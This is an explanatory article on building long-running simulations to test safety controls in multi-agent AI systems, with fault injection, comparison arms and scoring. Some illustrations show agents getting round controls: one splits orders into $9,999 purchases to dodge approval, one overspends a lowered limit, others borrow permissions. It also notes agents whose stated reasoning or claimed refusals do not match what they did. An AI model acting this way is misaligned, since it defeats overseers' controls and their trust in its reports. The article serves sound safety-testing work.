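# Testing the safety controls of multi-agent AI systems in long-running simulations

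## Why test agents together instead of one at a time?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose messages or actions affect one another, together with the tools, memory and safeguards they share. Businesses have begun to use agents for software development, customer service and internal administration, and some of these agents hand work to each other. Before deploying such a group, its developers can test its safety controls in a simulation, where the real agents act on an artificial environment and their actions have no outside effect. A safety control is a safeguard around or between agents that prevents, detects, limits or undoes harm, such as a spending limit or a rule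 that a person must approve certain actions.

It would take less work to test each agent alone and release the group once every member has passed. Most work on agent safety has focused on individual agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of a study it commissioned from Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute. Whether testing agents alone is good enough depends on how they interact once they are connected.

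### Agents and the links between them

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the full study behind that summary, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues define an agent as a system that works in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web search or code editor, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. The loop lets an agent change course when a step fails. A fixed sequence of calls to a language model is not an agent under this definition. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "negotiate" as shorthand for output that would count as planning or negotiating if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

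A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. The simplest link is a direct message. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, message or file to another, as when a routing agent reads a customer's query and gives it to a billing agent. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, as when one edits a shared calendar, document or codebase and another later reads the change and acts on it. Many systems use a message protocol, an agreed set of rules for how messages are formatted and sent, so that agents from different makers can connect. But these rules don't determine how agents interpret a message, so two agents can exchange a valid message with a field called "deadline" and still attach different consequences to it.

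The risk of problems arising between agents varies widely across systems. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found none that had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. In the tightly restricted customer-facing systems they heard about, one agent typically passes the whole query to another in a single handoff, and often only one agent is active at a time, so little can go wrong between them. Some coding products are more advanced and already start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

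### What a long exchange adds

In a long-running simulation, agents interact over many rounds and carry forward their memory and shared files. An agent works from its instructions on its first step, but after a week it also works from whatever it and the other agents have written down.

The AI Village is a public experiment by the research initiative AI Digest in which agents share a group chat, email and documents, and work on each goal for one to three weeks. It began with four agents running for two hours a day. By the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Each session starts with a prompt containing the agent's current goal, recent chat and memory file. After 40 actions, the agent chooses what to add to the file. When the file grows too long, the agent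 summarises it and continues from the summary.

So a decision late in the second week may rest on a summary of earlier summaries. Kozobarich observes that these summaries keep conclusions more often than the doubts that came with them. For example, a note that an issue "has been resolved" stays in the file after the evidence for it has dropped out, and the next session starts from that note. Other agents may then read the claim and build on it. The Village is a field site with no controlled comparisons, so it can show that this happens but not how often it causes harm elsewhere.

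A safety control that works at first can also fail later in a long run. Reid and colleagues imagine a company whose procurement agent has authority to spend up to $20,000. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days, during which the company realizes it meant to set the limit at $10,000 and lowers it. But the procurement agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, so it closes the deal above the new limit. In a one-hour test with a fixed limit, the control would have appeared to work.

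### Safe agents, unsafe system

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) made the central claim of Gradient Institute's work before the 2026 study. They wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

In one illustration, an invented retailer uses two agents. The stock agent has to keep products available, and the cash agent has to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. A product occasionally sells out, so the stock agent raises its orders to hold three months' supply. The cash agent delays the orders because they tie up money, and the stock agent starts marking every order "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts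 and alternates between shortages and surpluses, while both agents technically meet their own targets. The approval rule is an ordinary safety control, and it fails because another agent has a reason to get around it.

The retailer's failure seems to be the result of bad management, since somebody should have noticed that its two targets conflicted before any software was involved. But agents can also cause a failure when they are working towards the same end, as in a second invented example from Reid and colleagues. An agent that manages a power grid during a blackout reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation goes down again, even though each agent handled the word correctly by the standards of its own field.

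The general argument for testing agents together has three parts. Some failures need at least two agents to occur, like the mismatch over "stable". Some aren't caused by any single faulty agent, so an inspector who examines the agents one by one finds nothing to repair. And one agent's ordinary mistakes can grow as others accept and build on them. Reid and colleagues add that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents, which limits how much anyone can predict by studying the designs.

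These examples are made up, so they show only that such failures are possible. An empirical study by Cemri and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. That is a large share, but most of the failures had other causes. Testing agents individually is still necessary, because many of the errors that spread through a group begin as one agent's mistake.

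The claim also does not imply that groups are usually worse than their members. The 2025 report acknowledges that several agents voting on an answer can sometimes correct an individual's error. If connecting agents can either reduce or increase the risk, a developer cannot learn from individual tests which has happened in a particular system. This is a better reason to test the group than presuming that groups are dangerous.

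The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes these failures as an entirely new set of risks but also concedes that none of them is entirely new. Both statements are probably fair. The risks are new compared with those of a lone agent, which has no colleagues to misread, but human organisations have always had teams that work against each other. The department argues that agents do this faster and on a larger scale, with fewer chances for a person to step in.

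### The main kinds of safety control

Developers have a fairly standard stock of safeguards to draw on, most of them borrowed from ordinary software and office practice.

| Safety control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Restricts the tools, data or money an agent can use | A support agent can look up an order but cannot issue a refund |
| Structured message format | Replaces free text with fixed fields | An insurance agent passes on a claim number, incident date and amount instead of a paragraph |
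| Filter | Removes or blocks content on its way in or out | Software strips hidden text from a web page before an agent reads it |
| Alarm | Flags behaviour that looks wrong | A range check flags a sales forecast ten times the usual size |
| Human approval | Holds an action until a person agrees to it | A manager confirms every purchase above a set amount |
| Rate limit | Caps how fast or how much an agent can act | An agent can call an outside service 100 times an hour and no more |
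| Rollback | Returns the system to an earlier saved state | An operator restores the files from the last checkpoint before an error |
| Shutdown that reaches sub-agents | Stops an agent and every agent it has started | Stopping a coordinating agent also stops the five research agents it launched |

Reid and colleagues separate controls that prevent a failure from controls that limit one already under way. Permission limits and message formats belong mainly to the first group, and rollback and shutdown to the second. Reid and colleagues prescribe no particular set of controls, reasoning that a failure that is tolerable in one deployment may be unacceptable in another. Both groups rely on records of which agent did what and on whose authority, since without them nobody can establish afterwards whether a control worked.

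The message format is perhaps the easiest to underrate. In another of their examples, a contractor asks an office assistant agent for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in plain words. The message is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel, so the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent sees that the two fields are empty and asks about them.

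Several of these controls work differently with a group of agents than with a single agent. An agent that lacks permission for an action may ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. A reviewer who reads ten approval requests a day carefully may approve them with little scrutiny when a dozen agents send hundreds. Shutting down a coordinating agent can leave its sub-agents running with nobody in charge. A developer learns little about these cases by testing each control against one agent.

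### Who can simulate the whole system

How completely a developer can test a group depends on who governs the agents in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings.

In the first, one organisation runs every agent. A typical example is a company's internal help desk, where agents sort requests, reset passwords and set up accounts. The organisation can inspect, change or stop any of them.

In the second, several organisations connect their agents under shared rules, but each controls only its own. A buyer's procurement agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent under a standing agreement. The study compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow a common framework.

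In the third setting, agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet. A personal assistant agent that checks its user in for flights and deals with customer-service systems may have no information about who operates the agent at the other end, or whether the other party is an agent at all. There is no common authority over the parties, and the study recommends treating every counterparty as potentially hostile.

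A developer can simulate the full system only in the first setting, where one party has all the agents and knows how they work. When several organisations are involved, none can put the others' agents into its own sandbox (an isolated computer environment for testing), but they can agree to test together in a shared one. Otherwise, a developer can build stand-ins for the missing agents, for instance from copies of its own, but the simulation is then only as good as the developer's guesses about how the real agents behave. On the open internet, the range of possible counterparties is unlimited and keeps changing. A booking agent that did well among a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later. In this setting, a developer can at most check how its own agents cope with a capable and hostile stand-in.

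Even in the first setting, testing "in full" means that every agent is present, not that the test explores everything the agents might do. Runs that begin from the same state can end differently because language models' outputs are partly random, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that current methods rely on simplified simulations that leave a wide gap between test and deployment. The setting can also change without the developer choosing to change it. For example, a help line built for human customers involves an outside agent as soon as one customer uses an agent to communicate with it.

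### What a test before deployment has to settle

Reid and colleagues discuss testing in terms of validity, which is the question of whether a test measures what its users think it measures and supports the conclusions they draw from it. Their discussion, together with the problems above, gives a developer a list of things to find out before release:

- Do the simulated situations cover what the agents will meet in use, including time pressure and cases where one agent knows something the others do not?
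- Does the measurement capture the thing that matters? A count of messages in which agents express agreement, for example, is a poor measure of how well they coordinate.
- Did the safety control make the difference, or would the run have ended just as well without it?
- Does the result recur when the developer repeats the run, and does it still hold after days of accumulated memory?
- Does success in the simulation predict success in real use, with real users and systems?
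- If the test is wrong and the system passes when it should have failed, how bad are the consequences, and can anyone reverse them?

Reid and colleagues doubt that any single method can answer all of these questions. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence and testing in stages, so that the group's exposure to real consequences grows gradually.

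## How is a long-running simulation of communicating agents built?

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simplified scenarios, then moving to a sandbox with realistic constraints, and finally to a small real-world pilot. The first two stages take place in simulation. Their 2025 report divides a multi-agent simulation into four parts: the environment, the agents, the infrastructure that carries messages between agents, and the safety controls. A developer can run some of these exactly as they will run in deployment but has to imitate the rest.

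### The four parts

The environment is everything the agents observe and act on. For a customer-service system, that means the order database, the payment service, the customers and the passage of time. The developer has to simulate most of it, because mistakes in the real environment would affect real people. Reid and colleagues mention three ways to do this: write rules from knowledge of the business, use a predictive model, or have a language model narrate what happens next.

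Simulations tend to be tidier than the companies they imitate. If every document arrives in a neat format, the test won't show whether the agents can cope with a rambling email, and if they have five tools instead of fifty, it won't show whether they can pick the right one from a large set. Adding detail helps only up to a point, since a very detailed simulation can look like a realistic company in general and still be hard to match to the particular company that wants the test results.

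The simulation should use real agents, with the same model, instructions, tools and memory software that they will have when deployed. Reid and colleagues argue that a developer who rewords an agent's instructions or gives it one more tool is effectively testing a different agent. They suggest deliberately rewording the instructions, without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour shifts. If a developer substitutes a cheaper model to save money on a long run, the results are evidence about how a group of agents using that cheaper model behaves.

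The infrastructure consists of message formats, queues and shared databases, and a developer can usually run the same software in the test as in deployment. But the test tends to lack faults. On a developer's own machine, messages arrive promptly and in order, while in real use some arrive late or not at all. Testers can add faults deliberately. *ARE* (2025) describes Meta Superintelligence Labs' platform for building simulated environments. The platform can make tools fail at random, change how an agent has to call them, and send in irrelevant events while the agent works.

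The safety controls are mostly software too, so a developer can install the real ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, places them at every stage of an agent's work: input filters, checks of a plan against its constraints, permission gates on actions, anomaly detection afterwards, and logs throughout. Human approval is harder to reproduce. A simulation that runs day and night will probably replace the manager with a script or another model, which answers at once and never gets tired. The test can then show that requests reach the approval step, but it provides little evidence of how carefully a busy person would read them.

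### One cycle of the loop

The software that runs the simulation repeats the same cycle until the run ends. Platforms differ in the details, but a basic version looks like this:

```
load the starting state, the agents and the controls
while time remains:
    world.apply(events now due)                      # 1 update the world
    agent   = scheduler.next()                       # 2 choose who acts
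    context = instructions + memory + new messages   # 3 assemble the context
    action  = model(context)                         # 4 obtain an action
    verdict = controls.check(agent, action, world)   # 5 check permissions
    if verdict == "allow":
        result = world.apply(action)                 # 6 change the state
    else:
        result = "refused" or "waiting for approval"
    deliver(result, permitted messages)              # 7 deliver messages
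    log(time, agent, context, action, verdict, result)   # 8 log everything
    update memory and advance the clock
```

For example, the procurement agent's company lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The change is a scheduled event, so the limit in the simulated company's records changes in step 1. In step 2 the scheduler picks the procurement agent, perhaps because a message from the seller is waiting.

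The model keeps nothing between calls, so in step 3 the software has to gather everything the agent will work from, including its instructions, the seller's offer of $15,000, and a memory file that still gives the limit as $20,000. In step 4 the model returns an order for $15,000.

The outcome of step 5 depends on how the company built its control. If the check reads the current limit from the records, it refuses the order. If it relies on the authority that the agent obtained on the first day, the order goes through and step 6 takes the money out of the simulated account. Step 7 gives the agent its refusal or receipt and passes any reply to the seller's agent, which sees it in its next turn.

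Step 8 has to record refusals as well as completed actions. A blocked order changes nothing in the accounts, so nobody could tell from them alone whether a control had stopped ten bad orders or never had to act. The log should also hold more than the agents' own descriptions of what they did. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its action. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, therefore judge each run with a program that inspects the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls. If an agent announces a harmful action but has not carried it out, the program does not count the announcement as a violation.

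### Turns or a clock

The loop above lets one agent act at a time, which suits a conversation but not every situation. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes three engines in Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations with many language-model actors. The sequential engine enforces turns. The simultaneous engine lets all actors act in the same step, as when traders submit their orders together. The asynchronous engine lets each actor act at any time, as people do on social media.

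The drawback of taking turns is that the world usually stands still while an agent works, so the agent can never be too slow. τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, works this way. Vending-Bench, another test, moves time forward only when the agent acts, and it delivers all the new events, such as customers' purchases, in one batch each simulated morning.

*Gaia2* (2026), a set of agent tests built on Meta's platform, uses a continuous clock. Simulated time passes while a model is responding, so outside events can occur before it finishes. New notifications wait in a queue, and the software adds them to the agent's context just before the next call to the model. For testing safety controls, a continuous clock seems better than one that pauses, at least where delay matters. A twenty-minute wait for a manager's approval has no effect if the simulation is paused, but on a running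 clock the price may change in that time and other agents may go ahead without waiting.

A continuous clock would make long runs too slow to be practical if it always kept pace with real time. When an agent on Meta's platform calls a tool to wait, the simulation jumps from one scheduled event to the next, so a scenario of several hours can finish in minutes. This saves less time with a group of agents, because the clock can jump only when none of them is busy.

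### Tools and the people on the other end

Developers can write simulated tools as ordinary code. An email app in *ARE* is a small Python program with its own store of messages, and its tools for sending and deleting messages work on that store. A message that an agent sends on Monday is therefore still there on Friday. *ARE*'s simulated smartphone has 101 such tools across its apps. This approach is reliable, but developers have to write every tool.

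The alternative is to have a language model make up a tool's output. Concordia does something similar for the whole environment. It borrows the game master from tabletop role-playing games, where one player describes the world and decides the results of the others' actions. In Concordia, the game master is software built around a language model. An actor states what it is trying to do, and the game master decides what happens and tells each actor what it can observe.

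A narrated world can respond to actions that no programmer foresaw, but it can also lose track of facts, so Concordia keeps important quantities in code. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), a study that used Concordia, explains that the game master works out how an action affects these quantities, records the changes and checks that they are valid. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a range between free narration and hard-coded limits, and say that one environment usually has both.

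A simulation that tests a spending limit should almost certainly track the account balance in code. If a model generates the balance, a payment can go through because the model made a mistake, and the log will make it look as if the control had failed. A model can safely write a simulated supplier's small talk.

Developers can also connect real applications to the simulation. Meta's platform does so through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools. With a real application, the developer doesn't have to guess how the tool behaves, but must keep the agents' actions inside a test account. Feng and colleagues put a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway records every call and can pass along the true result unchanged, add text before or after it, or replace it. A tester can use the same setup to find out what a group of agents does when one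 tool returns something false.

Designers face a similar choice with the people and outside agents in a simulation. Scripted ones send fixed messages at fixed times or under set conditions. In one scenario on Meta's platform, a user wants his mother's streaming password and asks the agent to forward it to his father when it comes. The agent has asked for it in a chat app, but the script has the mother reply by email, so the agent has to notice a message where it wasn't looking. The script is the same in every run, which makes runs easy to compare, but the simulated mother can't respond to a question the scriptwriter didn't anticipate.

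A model can also play the counterparty. Meta's platform can replace an app with an agent that controls it, so the main agent has to ask for what it needs in words and never sees the app's output directly. Both sides run on the same model by default, which is convenient, but two copies of one model may share assumptions and understand each other better than agents from different makers would. Testers can also mix models, which is closer to the situation of a company whose agents deal with a supplier's agents.

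### Closed worlds and live data

The agents in a simulation need something to read. Meta's researchers filled their simulated smartphones with data about invented people, including a retired French physics professor and a Chinese professional athlete. A language model wrote the contacts, messages and calendars, about 400,000 tokens of raw text for each person (a token is a word or part of a word). The difficulty was keeping the apps consistent, since people in the messages also have to appear in the contacts. The team used a map of which apps depend on which to keep the content consistent, but did not handle more complicated links between apps.

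In a closed world, nothing changes unless the developer arranges it. Meta's researchers prefer this to the open web, which changes all the time and so makes tests hard to repeat, especially tests in which agents write or edit things. The simulated town in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) instead receives New York's actual weather, current news and some access to the internet, so the agents respond to events that no experimenter wrote. This also means that when the agents' behaviour changes in the second week, the cause may be a news story rather than something that happened between them.

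A live connection also weakens the isolation that makes simulation safe, since an agent that can access the internet may also be able to affect it. Akkil and colleagues keep that access within a sandbox, and an experimenter can switch the live signals off. A middle option is to give every run the same feed, as they did with the weather and news when they compared several copies of the town.

### Memory and saved states

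An agent's memory grows throughout a long run, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to select which memories to give it at each step. *Generative Agents* (2023), which introduced a simulated town called Smallville, presented an influential design for doing this. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) breaks that design into modules. One stores the agent's observations, another retrieves those relevant to the current situation, and a third condenses them into more general reflections, which go back into the store. The agent then plans and acts on what it has retrieved.

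Every way of condensing an agent's history leaves something out. Retrieval keeps the full record intact but may miss an important entry. A running summary always reaches the agent but can omit the doubts behind a conclusion, as Kozobarich observed in the AI Village. Software that automatically stores every event produces a complete but bulky record, while an agent that chooses its own notes produces a short record of what it considered important. Since memory is part of the agent, a developer who wants to test a particular system should use that system's own memory software, including its faults.

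Long runs also need saved states, because computers crash and because a tester may want to return to the same moment and change one thing. The developer has to save more than the files. On Meta's platform, the state of the environment also includes the clock and the notifications that agents have yet to receive. In a multi-agent system, the developer also has to save each agent's memory and current context. Otherwise, an agent might resume on Wednesday with no record of what it promised on Tuesday.

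Meta's environment always responds to the same actions in the same way if it starts from the same state and seed (a number that determines the software's random choices). The agents' behavior can vary, so two runs from one saved state can still diverge within a few steps. To start each run the same way, Feng and colleagues record how a language model sets up each scenario, for example by placing an email with a password in a simulated inbox. The software saves those steps as a script and replays it exactly before every later run.

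### From Smallville to Project Sid

The best-known platforms for running many agents over time grew out of social simulation, and safety testers have adopted their designs. In *Generative Agents* (2023), the agents live in Smallville, a small town that resembles the computer game The Sims. The software stores the town as a tree, with the whole world at the root, places such as houses and cafés below it, and objects such as tables at the leaves. Each agent remembers only the parts it has seen, as they were when it last saw them, so its beliefs can be out of date. The same can happen to an office agent when a shared file changes after the agent has read it.

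Concordia, introduced later in 2023 in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, uses a game master instead of a fixed game. The game master gives each actor only part of the state, such as its own location but not the others'. This matters for tests of communication, because agents that can see everything have no need to tell each other anything.

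In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera AI ran up to a thousand agents in one simulation inside the game Minecraft. Each agent had several modules running at the same time, so that it could do several things at once in a real-time world, and a single bottleneck for its decisions, so that it would remain coherent. The runs were short compared with those of a deployed system. According to Akkil and colleagues, Smallville covered one to seven simulated days, and Project Sid ran for four hours.

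### The architecture of Emergence World

In 2026, the company Emergence AI released Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Its main study ran ten agents in each copy of the town for 15 days. The town follows New York time, so a simulated day lasts as long as a real one. The platform stores agents' memories, conversations and relationships in a database, and keeps images and other media in separate storage. According to Emergence AI's post *Emergence World*, this separation lets a run continue for weeks without losing its state.

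Each agent has three kinds of memory. The episodic memory is a timestamped record of events, actions and dialogue that the software writes automatically and the agent searches as needed. The reflective diary holds summaries that the agent writes for itself from time to time. The relationship record describes the agent's relationship with every other agent, including alliances, conflicts and trust levels, so the agent doesn't have to work these out again from old conversations.

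The software builds a new prompt at the start of every turn. The prompt contains the time and weather, the agent's role, relationships and stored memories, dated summaries of past experiences and conversations, and the full text of recent conversations that the software has not yet summarised. It also contains a short list of core beliefs, called the agent's "soul", which overrides everything else in the prompt. The agent can add to this list, so a belief it forms on the third day could still take priority over its other memories on the fifteenth.

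Agents do everything through tools, including speaking. The software discards any ordinary text that an agent writes at the end of its turn. There are over 120 tools in three layers:

- About 30 core tools are always available, for moving around, sending messages, planning and managing memory.
- About 40 more appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests that they are relevant, such as tools for posting on the town billboard.
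- Up to 50 depend on the situation. Some require the agent to be in a certain place, some require an event such as an invitation, and some need another agent's consent.

An agent must go to the town hall before it can vote. The software that runs the town enforces this rule, so a call to the voting tool fails anywhere else. Akkil and colleagues consider such restrictions stronger than instructions in a prompt, which work only as long as the model follows them. However, the main text of their paper restricts voting, complaints and research to particular buildings, while the list of tools in the appendix shows no restriction on any of these. Anyone relying on the restrictions would have to check them in the released configuration.

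The software does not stop agents from breaking the rules against theft, violence and arson. The town provides tools for stealing credits, punching another agent and setting fire to a building. Their descriptions mark these acts as illegal or criminal, but the tools work if an agent calls them in the right place. Akkil and colleagues designed the town this way to see whether agents would obey a rule that they were able to break. Agents need influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it before adding that physical violence is criminal. The location rules therefore test whether agents can work within limits that the software enforces, while the criminal rules test whether they follow written rules under some pressure to break them.

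The economy also puts pressure on the agents. Every agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs credits. Each agent begins with three and can earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. Agents can also pay or rob each other.

Agents can change the town's rules through proposals, which need 70% approval to pass. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, remove an agent or add a new tool. Four hidden agents handle the administration. One manages proposals and carries out those that pass, one writes a daily newspaper, one rejects low-effort blog posts, and one reviews the code of any new tool for bugs and security problems before the other agents can use it. The code reviewer is itself a safety control, but because it is a language model, it is less certain to work than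 a check enforced by the software.

The platform logs every action, line of dialogue, memory entry, vote and tool call with its context. A separate ledger records each transfer of credits, so if an agent begs for help because it has no credits left, an analyst can look up its balance.

Akkil and colleagues can also introduce shocks, such as a sudden shortage or an agent that turns against the others. They kept the roles separate from the rest of the software so other researchers can model different roles. A company testing its own controls on such a platform would still have to replace the residents with its own agents and the town with its own tools and records.

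## How can a simulation show that a safety control works?

A simulated town like Emergence World can show that agents steal or set fires when the software lets them, but not whether a particular safeguard would have stopped them. To find that out, a developer has to run the same situations with and without the safeguard and count how often each version ends badly.

Suppose an insurer uses three agents. An intake agent reads claims and supporting documents, an assessment agent decides what the insurer owes, and a payment agent sends the approved payments in one batch at five o'clock each day. The developer simulates ten working days, and on day two a false document enters the shared folder. In one scenario, the document is a letter wrongly stating that the policy for a large block of flats covers flood damage. Flood claims from the flats arrive over the following days.

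The developer is testing two safeguards. One is a structured handoff, a form that the intake agent must complete and that software checks against the insurer's policy records. The other is an automatic stop, which suspends the day's payments if the assessment agent has approved more than five claims under one policy. At least one unauthorised payment occurs in 12 of 60 runs without the safeguards and in 3 of 60 runs with both.

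Developers need to test the system both with and without the safeguards to judge how much they help. Without them, 48 of 60 runs still ended without a wrong payment, perhaps because the assessment agent looked up the policy for itself. With them, the number rose to 57, so the safeguards probably made the difference in about nine runs. A developer who tested only the protected version might credit them with all 57.

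### A claim and a fair comparison

A test needs a prediction that the results could contradict. The insurer's might be that, with both safeguards on, fewer ten-day runs will contain a payment that the policy records don't support, and the share of valid claims paid by day ten will fall by no more than two percentage points. The developer should write down this prediction and the definition of an unauthorised payment before the first run. Otherwise, after seeing the results, the developer may be tempted to choose whichever measure makes the safeguards look best.

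The comparison arm consists of runs in which the control is absent or switched off. Everything else should be the same in both arms, including the starting files, the claims, and the minute the false letter arrives. Simulation suits this kind of experiment because, as Reid and colleagues note in their 2025 report, an experimenter can vary any part of a simulation, including the safety controls.

The testing software can distort the comparison if only one set of runs passes through it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents and traced the consequences. To avoid this problem, they put their undamaged runs through the same interception software, which passed each message on unchanged, so that any delay it added would affect both sets of runs.

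They also checked that each fault had arrived. In 318 of the 16,200 runs with a scheduled fault, it never did, and the team left these runs out of its analysis of the faults' effects. The insurer could likewise drop runs in which the intake agent never opened the false letter. That would make the comparison unfair if the new form prompts the agent to open more documents, because different kinds of runs would be dropped from the two arms. It is safer to report the result for all runs as well.

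If the scoring program counts no unauthorised payments in either arm, then the agents made none or the program missed them. The developer can check the program with a seeded failure, meaning one planted deliberately. For example, the developer can write an unauthorised payment into the simulated ledger and see whether the program counts it.

The fault must also be able to cause harm when the control is off. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of protective measures, one fault replaced a message with an out-of-date copy. The agents succeeded every time even without protection, so those runs couldn't show whether the protection worked.

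Finally, the developer should reserve some scenarios for testing and not use them to tune the control. Developers adjust a control after watching it fail, and a form tuned only on the flood letter might reject any claim that mentions floods. The insurer's 60 runs per arm could consist of 20 reserved scenarios, each run three times, with false documents about subjects such as theft cover and lapsed policies. If the developer changes the control in response to one of these scenarios, that scenario becomes a tuning scenario and the next test needs a new one in its place.

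### Planting faults in the system

The false letter is an example of fault injection, which means deliberately adding an error, delay, outage or false message to see how a system responds. Engineers used this method on hardware and ordinary software long before language models existed. Its main advantage is that testers don't have to wait for a rare failure to happen by chance.

Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend injecting faults into handoffs, document retrieval, memory, tools and outside services. The fault might be a missing sub-agent, a late reply or two tools that return contradictory results. The tester then records whether the group of agents contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

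The software can intervene at a handoff, after one agent writes a message and before the next agent reads it. Zhou and colleagues did this to drop, delay or corrupt messages, or to remove part of their content. The choice of fault matters when testing alarms, because a lost message tends to cause a visible error, while an incomplete one can pass for a normal message. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% had continued without any immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% when messages had missing content and zero when evidence was lost at the final handoff. A developer who tests an alarm only with lost messages will probably overestimate how well it works.

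These figures use a strict definition of failure. In some tasks, a run with the right final answer still failed if the evidence behind it was incomplete, so the figures aren't rates of wrong answers. This definition is reasonable for an insurer, which needs to justify its payments.

The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of connecting agents on one set of website administration tasks. In two of them, the agents still completed 35% to 76% of tasks, depending on the model, when a tool's result went missing, because they could often look up the page again. When the final evidence went missing, they completed none, because they had already finished browsing and could not go back for it.

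For tools, testers can use a gateway like that of Feng and colleagues. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, the software around each tool randomly selects before each call whether the agent will receive the true result, an altered result or an error. The experiments test timeouts, usage limits and partial responses both separately and together, which helps to identify the fault that caused a failure. A developer who compares two arms should replay the same schedule of faults in both, because otherwise one arm may face harsher faults by chance.

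Researchers have paid less attention to memory faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but its developers were still working on memory faults. This is a significant gap for long simulations. A tester with saved states can work around it by pausing a run on day four, changing one note in an agent's memory, and resuming twice from that point, once with the control on and once with it off.

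### Testing the human reviewer

Human approval is also a safety control, and testers can test it by planting errors for reviewers to find. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known-bad outputs, or replays of past near misses, into the queue of requests awaiting approval. The share of these that reviewers catch is the seeded-error detection rate.

The tester knows the right answer to a fabricated item in advance. A past case has to be reviewed first by someone with plenty of time and information. The tester then compares that verdict with what reviewers decide under a normal workload. If reviewers catch an error when they have plenty of time but miss it among 200 other requests, the problem is probably the workload rather than a lack of knowledge. Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agents.

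Reviewers have to trace errors to their source as well as spot bad requests. The 2025 report from Reid and colleagues gives the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads one number, which leads other agents to order too much material and book too much transport. The tester shows the resulting plans to a supply chain manager and measures the "time to discovery", or how long the manager takes to trace the problem back to that number. This test requires a real manager rather than a script.

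### Measures of a control's performance

No single measure is enough to judge a control, since a payment agent that never pays anyone has a perfect record on unauthorised payments. The main measures are:

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with harm | Runs with at least one harmful outcome, divided by all runs in the arm | 12 of 60 without the safeguards, 3 of 60 with them |
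| Detection rate | Faults that the control flags, divided by faults that arrived | Share of false documents that lead to a returned form or a stop |
| Time to detection | Simulated time from the fault's arrival to the first correct alarm | From the letter's arrival to the first returned flood claim |
| Agents reached | Number of agents that record or act on the false information | One if only the intake agent notes the false cover, three if money goes out |
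| Recovery time | Time from detection until the system's records are correct again | Until staff have recovered the money and deleted the false note |
| False alarms | Alarms or blocks on harmless actions | Valid claims returned, or payments suspended after a real storm |
| Useful work lost | Fall in valid work completed, compared with the arm without the control | Extra valid claims still unpaid on day ten |

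Time to detection is easy to misreport. If an alarm catches half of the faults within an hour and misses the rest, its average over the faults it caught is still under an hour. The share of all faults caught within a fixed time, such as one day, is a more accurate measure because it counts the missed faults.

An agent that only receives a false message shouldn't count as reached. Zhou and colleagues recorded this kind of consequence only when a later agent accepted or used the altered information. The developer should also record the size of the harm, because a $200 mistake and a $200,000 mistake add equally to the share of harmful runs.

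Measuring false alarms and lost work requires runs with no planted fault. These runs also need the comparison arm, because agents fail at many legitimate tasks even without a safety control. In tests by Feng and colleagues that contained nothing hostile, agents completed about 70% of their tasks on average. If adding a control lowered that figure to 68%, the control would account for about two of the 32 percentage points of unfinished work.

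### Scoring what happened

An agent may claim to have refused a request after carrying it out, or claim to have done something that had no effect. Feng and colleagues' scoring programs therefore check the final state of the environment first, such as the simulated ledger, and use the record of tool calls only if that state isn't enough to tell what happened. Tool calls come second because they show what the agent tried to do, which may have failed. The agent's own words count only when they are the harm, as when it reveals a password in a reply.

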